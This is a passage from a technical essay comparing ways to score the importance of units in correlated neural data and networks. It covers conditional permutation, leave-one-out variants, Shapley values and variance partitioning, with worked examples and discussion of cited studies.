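The leave-one-out score credits a unit only for what the others cannot supply, but refitting the decoder for every unit takes a lot of computation when the decoder is a large neural network. Permutation avoids refitting. In ordinary permutation, the researcher shuffles one unit's activity across trials, runs the fixed decoder on the altered data and measures the increase in error. The shuffling destroys the unit's relation to the other units as well as its relation to the target.

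Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, developed a version that preserves the relation to the other units:

1. Fit a model that predicts the unit's activity from all the other units.
2. On each test trial, subtract the prediction from the actual activity to get the residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals across trials and add them to the predictions.
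4. Run the fixed decoder with these new values and measure the increase in error.

They repeat the last two steps with different shuffles and average the results.

Suppose $X_1 = 2.5$ and $X_2 = 2.2$ on one trial of the two-copy model. The best prediction of $X_1$ from $X_2$ is $2.2/1.1 = 2.0$, so the residual is 0.5. If conditional permutation replaces this residual with one of −0.3 from another trial, $X_1$ becomes 1.7, and the decoder's estimate of the signal falls from 2.24 to 1.86. Ordinary permutation might replace $X_1$ itself with a value of −1.4 from another trial, which would reduce the estimate to 0.38. Conditional permutation keeps the average squared difference between the two units at 0.2, while ordinary permutation raises it to 2.2, just as resampling did.

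The increase in error depends on how much of the unit's variance the shuffle affects:

$$\text{ordinary: } 2w_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1) = 2 \times 0.227 \times 1.1 = 0.499$$

$$\text{conditional: } 2w_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1\,|\,X_2) = 2 \times 0.227 \times 0.191 = 0.087$$

Half of 0.087 is 0.043, the leave-one-out score. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, show that this relation also holds for non-linear models under squared error, as long as the model is the best possible predictor. If $\mu(X)$ is that model's prediction and $\tilde X$ is the data with unit $j$ conditionally shuffled, then

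$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X)-\mu(\tilde X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu(X)\,|\,X_{-j})\big] = \psi_j$$

Given the other units, the predictions before and after the shuffle are independent draws from the same distribution. The average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, so the damage has to be halved.

The researcher can also average the decoder's estimates over many shuffles before measuring the error. In the two-copy model, this has the same effect as replacing $X_1$ with its prediction from $X_2$, so the estimate becomes

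$$\frac{X_2/1.1 + X_2}{2.1} = 0.909\,X_2$$

This is exactly what a refitted decoder would compute from $X_2$ alone. The 0.206 of extra damage from keeping the old readout therefore disappears, even though the readout is unchanged, because the predicted value of $X_1$ compensates for the shortfall in the old weight on $X_2$.

Shuffling residuals is valid only if their size and spread don't depend on the other units. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, prove that under this condition the method's draws approach the right distribution as the prediction model improves, and note that Gaussian data meet the condition. Spike counts may not meet it, for example if a neuron's count varies more on trials when its neighbours are active. A residual of −5 from a busy trial might then be added to a prediction of one spike, giving a count of −4. Chamma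 and colleagues also describe using a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to group trials on which the unit's expected activity is similar. Each trial's new value is then drawn from that trial's group, which should avoid impossible counts.

### False positives in correlated data

Ordinary permutation can make a useless unit look important. Suppose that two units, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.9, and that the target equals $X_2$ plus noise, so $X_1$ has no effect of its own. With limited training data, a decoder might give them weights of 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1. Shuffling $X_1$ then increases the mean squared error by 0.018. Extra test trials don't reduce this increase, but they make the researcher more certain that it is above zero.

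Conditional permutation gives $X_1$ a score of exactly zero here, even though the decoder's weights are wrong. The new values of $X_1$ have the same relation to $X_2$ as the old ones, and the target depends on nothing else except noise, so the average error stays the same. If the decoder had correctly given $X_1$ a weight of zero, the score would be zero however badly the researcher had modelled the relation between the units. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove a general version, which they call double robustness. For a unit with no conditional importance, the score converges to zero if either the decoder or the method for drawing new values is accurate. The refitted leave-one-out score does not have this property because it is the difference between the errors of two separately fitted models, and those errors may not cancel.

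Chamma and colleagues compared the two kinds of permutation in simulations with 300 samples and 100 variables. They divided the variables into ten blocks and set the correlation within each block to 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The outcome depended on five variables, each from a different block, through a formula with linear, logarithmic and product terms. They trained a neural network to predict the outcome and checked which variables were significant at the 5% level under each method.

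Both methods ranked the variables almost equally well. But as the correlation rose, ordinary permutation flagged too many irrelevant variables as significant, while conditional permutation kept the rate of false positives at the intended level. The same difference appeared in a second set of simulations, with a correlation of 0.8, five kinds of outcome and 100 to 1,000 samples. In a wider comparison, leave-one-out scores also controlled false positives but often missed relevant variables.

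A false positive in these simulations is a variable that adds nothing once the others are known. This includes variables that correlate at 0.8 with one that matters and so carry much of the same information. An encoding model or a single-variable decoder would correctly give such variables a high score. Chamma and colleagues' results therefore show that ordinary permutation is a poor test of conditional importance, not that the extra variables are uninformative.

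Chamma and colleagues predicted characteristics such as age from brain scans and social variables for 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study. For age, ordinary permutation found 66 brain measurements important, and conditional permutation rejected 16 of them. They call these 16 findings spurious and attribute them to correlations between brain measurements, though they acknowledge that nobody knows the right answer for these data. Some of the 16 may change with age but duplicate other measurements, which would make them unnecessary for the prediction but still of interest to someone studying how the brain ages.

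### Why copies get almost nothing

Conditional permutation cannot solve the problem of copies, because the quantity it measures is small for every copy. Chamma and colleagues say that two highly correlated variables both have a conditional importance of zero, and that this follows from the definition, not from their procedure. They recommend removing such cases before the analysis and suggest scoring groups of variables in future work.

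In the two-copy model, the residual of $X_1$ has a variance of 0.191, with 0.100 from the unit's own noise and 0.091 from uncertainty about the signal. With ten copies, the other nine predict the signal so well that the residual variance falls to 0.111, and 90% of it is noise. The decoder also gives each copy a weight of only 0.099. Shuffling the residual therefore replaces one small amount of noise with another, and half the damage is 0.001.

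Such small scores are also hard to test. Verdinelli and Wasserman explain that the usual confidence intervals fail near zero because the estimate's distribution changes shape there. They extend the interval at each end by the outcome's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$, a solution they admit is ad hoc. With 1,000 trials and an outcome whose standard deviation is 1, this adds 0.032 on each side. The researcher might still detect the score of 0.043 for one of two copies, but not the score of 0.001 for one of ten. Reducing the extension to 0.001 would take a million trials. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that the significance test used by Chamma and colleagues needs a correction for the same reason.

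Du and colleagues think conditional scores work well for choosing which measurements to buy or keep, because a redundant measurement can be dropped. They recommend a different kind of score for describing which measurements carry the predictive signal.

### A score for units as if they were independent

In 2021, Verdinelli and Wasserman proposed a score based on a counterfactual question. What would the leave-one-out score have been if the unit had varied independently of the others? Let $x$ be the unit's activity, $z$ the activity of all the others, and $\mu(x,z)$ the average outcome for that combination. The decorrelated leave-one-out score keeps $\mu$ and the separate distributions of $x$ and $z$, but pairs every value of $x$ with every value of $z$:

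$$\psi_0 = \frac{\iint \big(\mu(x,z)-\mu_0(z)\big)^2\,p(x)\,p(z)\,dx\,dz}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}, \qquad \mu_0(z) = \int \mu(x,z)\,p(x)\,dx$$

To calculate it, the researcher holds the other units at their values on one trial and gives the unit its value from each trial in turn. The average of the predictions is $\mu_0(z)$, and their variance shows how strongly the outcome depends on the unit in that setting. The score is the average of this variance over trials, divided by the unit's own variance. The division was added later, and without it the score in a linear model would be the square of the unit's weight times the unit's variance.

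Verdinelli and Wasserman justify the score with three axioms:

- **Functional dependence:** the score is zero exactly when $\mu$ does not depend on the unit.
- **Freedom from correlation:** the score may depend on $\mu$, on the noise in the outcome and on the separate distributions of $x$ and $z$, but not on how $x$ and $z$ vary together.
- **Linear agreement:** if $\mu$ is a weighted sum of the units, the score is the square of the unit's weight.

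They concede that the last axiom is debatable. It makes the regression coefficient the standard of importance in a linear model. The ordinary leave-one-out score violates the second axiom because it shrinks as the units become more alike.

The decorrelated score can distinguish the cat detectors that neither decoding nor a single ablation could. Under the "or" rule, silencing B makes the report depend entirely on A, while holding B at 1 makes A irrelevant. These two settings are equally common, so A's average score is 0.5. B also scores 0.5, and C, which has no connection to the output, scores 0. The "and" rule gives the same three scores, so the method identifies which units the system uses but not how it combines them.

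The score is less useful for units in a decoder. The table applies all three approaches to the earlier examples. The first two score columns give shares of the signal's variance, and the last gives the squared decoder weight.

| Example | Unit | Alone | Given the others | As if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal copies | Either | 0.909 | 0.043 | 0.227 |
| Ten equal copies | Any | 0.909 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
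| Duplicate with extra noise | $X_1 = S + N_1$ | 0.909 | 0.076 | 0.826 |
| | $X_2 = X_1 + M$ | 0.833 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise cancelling | $X_1 = S + N$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| | $X_2 = N$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The score for one copy falls from 0.227 to 0.010 as the number of copies grows from two to ten, even though the definition removes correlation. This is because the best decoder changes when the researcher records more copies. The second axiom permits this because it treats $\mu$ as given. That assumption suits a network's fixed readout better than it suits a decoder. The noise voxel carries no signal but gets the highest possible rank in its example.

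In a linear model, multiplying the decorrelated score by the unit's variance gives the damage from holding the unit at its mean while keeping the readout fixed. For one of the two copies, that is $0.227 \times 1.1 = 0.249$, half the damage from ordinary permutation. So the criticism that ordinary permutation inflates a unit's score applies if the researcher wants to know what the unit adds to the others, but half that score correctly measures how strongly a linear readout depends on the unit.

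Du and colleagues' disentangled score uses independence differently. It converts the correlated units into independent hidden variables, scores those, and passes the credit back to each unit according to how closely that unit follows each hidden variable. Suppose two units have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a network's output equals the first unit. The decorrelated scores are 1 and 0, while the disentangled scores are 0.595 and 0.405 because the second unit carries most of the same signal. The two results are compatible because the decorrelated score shows which units the network uses, while the disentangled score shows which units carry the signal.

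### The price of removing correlation

The decorrelated score depends on combinations of activity that may be rare or absent in the data. In the two-copy model, the units differ by more than 1 on only 2.5% of trials. Pairing their values at random raises that share to half, so a fitted model has to extrapolate. For the cat detectors, calculating the score requires the output when A is active and B is silent, which never happens in the intact system.

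Verdinelli and Wasserman give an example in which a variable $X$ affects the outcome with a coefficient of 5, so its score should be 25. A second variable equals $3X^2$ plus noise. The two are uncorrelated, but the second reveals the approximate size of $X$. When $X$ is 2, the second variable is always near 12, yet computing the decorrelated score also requires a prediction for cases where $X$ is 2 and the second variable is near 0. In simulations with 1,000 samples, the estimated decorrelated score was much too low. The ordinary leave-one-out score avoids this problem because it uses only combinations that occur.

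The decorrelated score is also more sensitive than the leave-one-out score to errors in the fitted model. If the model is wrong by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the bias in the leave-one-out score is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, whereas the bias in the decorrelated score can be proportional to $\varepsilon$. The leave-one-out score is less sensitive because it compares two models that are each fitted to minimise error, and near a minimum a small mistake in the model barely changes the error.

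Statisticians can correct this bias in theory, but the correction gives each trial a weight of

$$\frac{p(x)\,p(z)}{p(x,z)}$$

which is enormous for combinations that rarely occur. In the two-copy model, a trial with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$ would have a weight of about 3,700, although each value is ordinary by itself. The estimate could then depend on a handful of unusual trials, and this is most likely when the units are strongly correlated, which is when a researcher would most want the score.

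The 2021 paper tested the corrected estimate on four simulated problems with 10,000 samples each, using three ways to fit the model. Across these 12 tests, the confidence intervals contained the true score in at most 88% of runs, and in four tests they did so in 5% or fewer. Verdinelli and Wasserman got better results by assuming that the outcome was linear in chosen functions of the unit, with effects that could vary with the other units. The intervals then contained the true score in at least 85% of runs in ten of the tests, but in only 30% and 0% in the other two. An assumption about the shape of the relationship can fill in for combinations of unit values missing from the data, but there are no data to confirm that it holds there.

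They also tried removing every other variable whose correlation with the unit exceeded 0.5, but the results were disappointing. In the two-copy model, this would remove the second copy and score the first by itself, which would answer a different question.

Missing combinations are less of a problem in an artificial network, because a researcher can set the units to any values and observe the output. However, the network may respond strangely to states that did not occur in training, as happens when an ablation inserts false information. The score then accurately describes the network's response to those states but may be a poor guide to its normal operation.

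### A modified leave-one-out score

In 2023, Verdinelli and Wasserman called the removal of correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommended a simpler alternative. They divide the ordinary leave-one-out score by the part of the unit's variance that the others cannot predict:

$$\psi_j^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X)-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_j-\nu_j(X_{-j}))^2\big]}$$

Here $\mu_{-j}$ is the best prediction of the outcome without unit $j$, and $\nu_j$ is the best prediction of the unit from the others. For one of the two copies, the result is $0.043/0.191 = 0.227$, the same as the decorrelated score. The two scores always agree in a linear model, but the modified score uses only combinations that occur in the data, and its bias is proportional to the square of the model's error.

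Outside linear models, correlation can still distort the adjusted score. Suppose the outcome is the square of a Gaussian unit with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a second Gaussian unit correlates with the first at 0.9. The first unit's decorrelated score is 2 whatever the correlation. Its ordinary leave-one-out score is too low, at 0.69, and dividing that by the unpredictable variance of 0.19 gives a score that is too high, at 3.62. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept this kind of distortion as less serious than the problems of estimating the decorrelated score, and conclude that no measure is perfect.

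The estimated score also depends on the model. In a simulation where the correct value was 25, a standard random forest underestimated the modified score, and the error grew as the variables became more correlated. Verdinelli and Wasserman reduced the bias by fitting a linear regression first and using the forest only for what the regression left unexplained.

Dividing by the unpredictable variance adds no information about near-perfect copies. As the copies become more alike, the numerator and denominator both approach zero, so small estimation errors cause large changes in their ratio. In the earlier example with 100 trials and a noise variance of 0.01, the weight on one copy was 0.50 with a standard error of 0.50, and the modified score estimates the square of that weight. For exact copies such as cat detectors A and B, the score is zero divided by zero. It is also undefined for C, so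 a researcher who can only observe the three detectors has no basis for telling them apart.

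## Dividing shared credit with Shapley values

When two units copy the same signal, scoring each alone gives both full credit, and scoring what each adds to the other gives both almost none. The Shapley value divides the credit between them. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way for players to share what they earn as a team. In the two-copy decoder, it gave each unit 0.476, half of what the pair achieved together.

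The general formula for unit $i$ among $n$ units is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all units, and $S is any subset that excludes unit $i$. The value function $v(S)$ is the system's performance when only the units in $S$ are available, measured so that performance with no units is zero. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the units in which exactly the members of $S$ come before unit $i$.

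For the cat detectors combined by an "or" rule, performance is the share of cats that the system reports. Detector A adds 1 if it joins before B and nothing if it joins after. It comes before B in half of the orders, so it scores 0.5. B also scores 0.5, and C, which has no connection to the output, scores 0. If the rule changes to "and", A adds 1 only when it joins after B, which again happens in half of the orders. The scores therefore stay the same, although silencing A alone now stops all cat reports.

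### The axioms and the role of the value function

Shapley proved that his formula is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the performance of the complete system, $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two units that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- Dummy: a unit that adds nothing to any subset scores zero.
- Linearity: if a measure of performance is the sum of two others, each unit's score is the sum of its scores on those two.

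Linearity lets a researcher score a unit on each picture separately and then add up the results. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) uses it this way when applying the formula to the filters of image-recognition networks.

All four axioms concern how to divide the credit once $v$ is known. They don't restrict how a researcher measures performance without some of the units, for example by refitting a decoder or setting their activity to zero.

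### Sampling when there are too many subsets

Three detectors have only eight subsets, but 256 units have about $10^{77}$. Researchers therefore estimate the scores by shuffling the units, removing them one at a time in that order, and recording how much performance falls at each step. A unit's estimated score is the average drop in performance when it is removed, taken over many shuffles.

The drops in a single order always sum to the complete system's performance, so the estimates add up correctly even in a small sample, but the individual scores are less certain. Detector A's contribution is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.16 after ten orders and 0.016 after a thousand. *Neuron Shapley* uses fewer measurements by applying a bandit algorithm, which selects the units to measure further after each round.

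### Multi-perturbation analysis

Neuroscientists began using the Shapley value because they were dissatisfied with single lesions. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, argued that even simple neuronal systems require lesioning several elements together. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. In this method, the players are neurons or brain areas, and the value of a subset is the system's performance when that subset is intact and everything else is lesioned.

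An experimenter can rarely test every combination of lesions in an animal. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) applied the method to data on eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Earlier researchers had destroyed pairs of neurons with a laser, testing 31 of the 256 possible combinations, and counted how often the worms reached a chemical that attracts them. Kaufman and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the results for the other combinations. On held-out combinations, the model explained 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the chemical.

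A pair called ASE had the highest score for all four chemicals reported. Another pair, ASH, had a negative score, meaning worms did better on average without it. For three of the chemicals, ASE also contributed less when ASH was intact. This fits later evidence that ASH helps worms avoid toxic substances.

Kaufman and colleagues argue that the scores are more accurate than the individual predictions, because errors cancel in the average if the predictor is unbiased. An unbiased predictor is hard to get when neurons are redundant. Suppose either of two neurons is enough for a behaviour and no animal in the data has lost both. Each single lesion looks harmless, and nothing in the data would lead the model to predict that losing both matters. Both neurons therefore score near zero, the same mistake that single lesions produce.

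Far more combinations go untested in patients. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to 272 patients and 150 brain regions and fibre tracts, which can be damaged in more than $10^{45}$ combinations. It finds that a few tracts, including the one that carries motor commands down to the spinal cord, make the essential contributions to movement. This makes anatomical sense, but nearly all the values used to calculate the contributions are predictions.

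Artificial networks remove this limitation. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They lesioned its neurons and connections one at a time, then in combinations drawn from 1,000 random orders, and kept the remaining weights fixed throughout.

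Silencing neuron 0 alone had almost no effect. Yet cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, and the Shapley values ranked neuron 0 first. Single lesions also suggested that two neurons hindered the network, while the Shapley values pointed to a third.

Fakhar and Hilgetag's conclusion that single lesions give biased results is too strong, because it assumes that researchers should want the average over all combinations. The single lesion of neuron 0 correctly showed that the rest of the network could play without it. The only mistake would be to infer that neuron 0 has no influence on the game, since the damage from cutting its self-connection is good evidence that it does.

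### From digit classifiers to Mixtral

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended multi-perturbation analysis to much larger networks. They also replaced the single measure of performance with the network's whole output, so each unit gets a separate score for every pixel, word or class. They set the ablated units to zero and left the rest of the network unchanged.

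Their smallest networks classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. They ranked 200 neurons and compared the 40 highest-scoring ones with the other 160. They found that regularisation concentrates the computation in a few neurons.

The largest network Dixit and colleagues studied was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight blocks of neurons called experts, for a total of 256, and a small router sends every token to two of the experts in each layer. Sampling 1,000 orders took just under nine days on one A100, a graphics processor for data centres. They found experts specific to particular languages, and they propose using the method to edit and compress networks as well as interpret them.

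To test the ranking, they removed the single top expert, the 70 lowest-scoring experts and the 40 highest-scoring ones. Compression requires such a test because low-scoring experts may still be necessary as a group. If 70 experts performed the same function and any one of them was enough, each would get a seventieth of the credit. They might all rank at the bottom, even though removing them together would eliminate the function.

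Removing the top expert alone is a single ablation. The damage may be larger or smaller than the expert's score, because the score averages over networks in which many other experts are missing. Removing any 40 experts might impair a model, so the damage from removing the 40 highest-scoring experts supports the ranking only if it exceeds the damage from removing 40 others.

### When an unused copy gets credit

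Dividing credit can mislead a researcher who wants to know which unit drives an output. Suppose a network's output equals the activity of unit 1. Unit 2 has no effect on the output, but its activity has a correlation of 0.9 with unit 1's. Both activities are Gaussian with a variance of 1.

One way to define the value function is to refit the readout for each subset and calculate the share of the output's variance that it explains. Unit 1 alone explains all of the variance. Unit 2 alone explains $0.9^2 = 0.81$ of it, because it is a good proxy for unit 1. If unit 1 comes first, it adds 1 and unit 2 adds nothing. If unit 2 comes first, it adds 0.81 and unit 1 adds the remaining 0.19. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.595 for unit 1 and 0.405 for unit 2.

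The other way is to keep the network fixed and hold each missing unit at its mean. When unit 1 is missing, the output is constant regardless of unit 2's value.

| Units available | Value with a refitted readout | Value in the fixed network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of unit 1** | **0.595** | **1** |
| **Shapley value of unit 2** | **0.405** | **0** |

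Both columns use the same formula and satisfy the same axioms. The dummy axiom gives unit 2 a score of zero only in the fixed network, because with a refitted readout, adding unit 2 to the empty set raises the value by 0.81. So the choice of value function alone determines whether the unused copy gets 40% of the credit or none.

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) examined such cases for computer simulations with uncertain inputs. When the two units have correlation $\rho$, the refitted scores are $1-\rho^2/2$ and $\rho^2/2$, so the unused unit's share approaches one half as the copy becomes perfect. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) calls this "Shapley's joke".

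The problem doesn't show up with the two noisy copies. With a fixed readout, a copy adds 0.703 if it comes first and 0.249 if it comes second, so its average is 0.476, the same as with refitting. The copies are interchangeable and the total is the same in both cases, so symmetry and efficiency allow only an equal split. An example with identical units therefore can't show which value function a researcher used.

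The fixed-network approach also has a version for models fitted to data. The researcher averages the model's output over a missing unit's values from other trials, instead of holding the unit at one value. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) compares this "marginal" approach with the "conditional" one, which uses only values consistent with the remaining units. The two approaches agree when the inputs are uncorrelated but not when they are correlated, in which case the marginal approach can create impossible combinations of values, as ordinary permutation does.

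### Dividing the credit in proportion

Another remedy keeps the refitted readout but changes how the orders count. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) replaces the equal weighting of orders with a proportional rule. For two units, the rule divides the total in proportion to their leave-one-out scores, written here as $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$:

$$\text{share of unit 1} = v(N)\,\frac{\psi_1}{\psi_1+\psi_2}$$

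In the unused-copy example, the leave-one-out scores are 0.19 and 0, so unit 1 gets all the credit. The table shows the results of both rules for this example and the earlier decoders.

| Example | Unit | Shapley value | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal copies | Either | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Unused copy | Unit 1 | 0.595 | 1 |
| | Unit 2 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Duplicate with extra noise | $X_1 = S + N_1$ | 0.492 | 0.909 |
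| | $X_2 = X_1 + M$ | 0.417 | 0 |
| Noise cancelling | $X_1 = S + N$ | 0.75 | 0.667 |
| | $X_2 = N$ | 0.25 | 0.333 |

The proportional rule is suited to finding the units that a function depends on. It is less suited to finding which units carry information, because it gives no credit to the noisier duplicate, even though the signal can be decoded well from that unit alone.

Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, compare the Shapley value with the proportional rule on the outcome $x_1 + x_2 + 0.001x_3$, where $x_3$ barely matters but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The Shapley value gives $x_3$ 20% of the credit, whereas the proportional rule gives it 0.00005%. To adapt the proportional rule to noisy data, they first select the inputs that appear to matter and then divide the credit among only those.

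This rule also fails for perfect copies. At a correlation of 0.999, the unused unit still gets zero credit, but at exactly 1, both leave-one-out scores are zero and the rule splits the credit equally. Near a correlation of 1, a small estimation error could shift most of the credit from one unit to the other.

### Four cases with and without correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman built their 2023 critique of Shapley values around a similar difficulty. They consider an outcome that depends on $d$ inputs, each with a variance of 1:

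$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \varepsilon$$

Only $X_1$ affects the outcome in the first two cases, and every input except $X_1$ affects it in the other two. The inputs are either independent or identical. The table gives the score of $X_1$, with numbers for ten inputs and non-zero coefficients of 1.

| Case | What affects the outcome | Inputs | Leave-one-out score of $X_1$ | Shapley value of $X_1$ | With ten inputs |
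|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only $X_1$ | Independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ | 1 |
| 2 | Only $X_1$ | Identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ | 0.1 |
| 3 | All except $X_1$ | Independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | All except $X_1$ | Identical | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ | 8.1 |

Verdinelli and Wasserman give $\gamma^2d^2$ for the fourth case, which would be 100 here. This can't be right because the inputs together explain a variance of only $9^2 = 81$, and by their formula ten identical inputs share it equally. The error doesn't affect their argument. Perfect dependence shrinks the score of a real cause to a tenth in the second case, and gives a large score to an input with no effect in the fourth.

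They conclude that correlation is as much a problem for Shapley values as for leave-one-out scores, contrary to what some of the method's advocates suggest. They also question the axioms. Most subsets of inputs make poor predictions, so it isn't clear why a unit's behaviour in those subsets should affect its score. It also isn't obvious that importance should add up, especially if inputs interact. Finally, they find a leave-one-out score easy to interpret but can't say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means.

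The second and fourth cases show a limit of the data rather than a defect in Shapley values. Let $\beta$ be 9 in the second case and $\gamma$ be 1 in the fourth. Since the inputs are identical, the outcome in both cases is nine times their common value plus noise, so the two data sets have exactly the same distribution. The Shapley value is 8.1 in both, and the leave-one-out score is 0 in both. Any other score calculated from the data must also be the same for both cases, so a better rule for dividing credit could not distinguish them.

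The unused copy with a correlation of 0.9 is the stronger objection. In that case the data identify the true dependence, because an ordinary regression with enough trials gives the units weights of 1 and 0. Unit 2 still gets a Shapley value of 0.405 when the readout is refitted, and more data would make that estimate more precise without moving it toward 0.

### Is an equal split fair?

Defenders reply that fairness requires an equal split. Iooss and Prieur describe the Shapley value as an equitable division, in which correlated inputs share their joint contribution. The scores are never negative when $v$ is explained variance, and as shares of the outcome's variance they sum to one, which makes the inputs easy to rank. Two inputs that determine each other exactly receive equal scores. Williamson and Feng, whom Verdinelli and Wasserman quote, make the same point about two collinear variables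 that each predict the outcome. Leave-one-out would score both variables zero, which hides their predictive value, while Shapley values give both the same positive score.

This is a good argument about prediction. If two electrodes provide the same signal, an analyst has no reason to give one more credit than the other for the decoder's success. Efficiency also prevents both electrodes from scoring almost nothing when together they explain 95% of the variance.

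The fairness argument for splitting credit is much weaker when the credit is causal. The symmetry axiom applies to units that add the same amount to every subset of the other units, which depends on the value function. Two perfect copies are symmetric if a researcher refits the readout, but not if a fixed network reads only one of them. In that case, the same axioms give all the credit to the copy the network reads. Fairness therefore justifies giving the unused copy a share only if the researcher wanted to divide predictive value.

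The critics have shown that a positive Shapley value does not imply that the system uses a unit, but not that the method divides predictive credit badly. Some of the disagreement comes from judging the method on a different task. *WeightedSHAP* (2022), for example, ranks features by how quickly they recover a model's prediction when an analyst adds them one by one. By this standard, the Shapley value more often picks the less influential of two features as their correlation rises. A score that shares credit between near-duplicates is a poor guide to choosing a short list of features, since the second duplicate adds little to the first.

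When the readout is refitted, each copy's equal share also shrinks as the researcher includes more copies, as it did for the ten noisy copies. In a fixed network, a unit that alone drives the output would still score 1 no matter how many unused copies the researcher included.

### Cost and unnatural states

Refitting the readout for every sampled subset takes a lot of compute. Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result that accurate inference requires a number of subsets proportional to the number of trials, which can mean fitting a model thousands of times. A fixed network needs no refitting but still requires many runs. For Mixtral, 1,000 orderings of 256 experts involve up to 256,000 ablated versions of the model. Completing them in nine days allows about three seconds for each.

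Most of the calculation also runs the fixed network in states far from normal operation. In a random order, a unit is equally likely to occupy any position, so on average half of the other units are missing when the researcher measures its contribution. Only one measurement in 256 tests an expert with all the others intact. Setting even one unit to zero can insert false information, and this method sets dozens or hundreds to zero at once.

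Suppose a model with 256 experts produces nonsense whenever more than 25 are missing. About 90% of the steps in each order then compare one broken model with another. Any real difference between the experts' scores can come only from the remaining 10%, and random variation in the broken models adds noise to every score.

Efficiency can be awkward in such states too. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, ablating all 144 heads did less damage than ablating only the 26 in the circuit. The Shapley values of all the heads would therefore sum to less than the damage from ablating the circuit alone.

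Researchers can give more weight to some subsets than others. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest favouring subsets that predict the outcome well and are nearly independent of the unit being scored. In two simulated examples, this brought the result closer to their decorrelated score, though they present it only as a proof of concept. *WeightedSHAP* lets the weights vary with the size of the subset. Favouring nearly complete subsets would keep a network closer to its normal state, but the scores would no longer be guaranteed to sum to the total. If all the weight goes to the largest subsets, the Shapley value becomes the leave-one-out score, and with a refitted readout the two noisy copies each score 0.043 again.

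## Crediting groups and separating shared from unique information

The Shapley value gives each of the two noisy copies 0.476 because it divides all the credit among individual units. A researcher can instead leave the shared credit undivided, either by reporting it as a separate amount or by scoring the copies together as a group.

### Variance partitioning

Variance partitioning separates what two units explain together into a part unique to each and a part they share. Let $v(1)$, $v(2)$ and $v(1,2)$ be the shares of the signal's variance that a refitted decoder explains with $X_1$, with $X_2$ and with both. Then

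$$\text{unique}_1 = v(1,2) - v(2), \qquad \text{unique}_2 = v(1,2) - v(1)$$

$$\text{shared} = v(1) + v(2) - v(1,2)$$

In the two-copy model, each copy's unique part is 0.952 − 0.909 = 0.043, and the shared part is 0.909 + 0.909 − 0.952 = 0.866. The three parts add up to the 0.952 that the pair explains.

The unique part is the leave-one-out score, so the method adds only one new number, the shared part, which distinguishes units with identical leave-one-out scores. For example, if two units each have a unique part of 0.043, the one with a shared part of 0.866 carries a strong signal that another unit repeats, while the one with a shared part of zero carries a weak signal of its own.

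Neuroscientists mostly use variance partitioning to compare sets of stimulus features in encoding models. Bang, Chung and Kim (2026), in *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, applied it to fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second clips. Their features came from a model that receives a clip and generates the next second of video. One set was the model's initial encoding of the clip, and the other was its internal activity during generation. Across the visual cortex, the unique part was 0.222 for the generation features and −0.006 for the clip encoding, and the shared part was 0.111, all adjusted for the noise ceiling.

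With unlimited data, a unique part can't be negative, because the best model can always ignore extra inputs. Here the combined model predicted new responses slightly worse than the generation features alone (about 0.327 versus 0.333). This can easily happen when a model has many weights and limited training data.

The "unique" 0.222 measures what a linear model gains from the video model's processing of the clip. It doesn't show that the clip lacks the information. The video model computes its activity from the clip and random noise, so a flexible enough encoding model could in principle compute the same features from the clip.

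### Why the shared part can be negative

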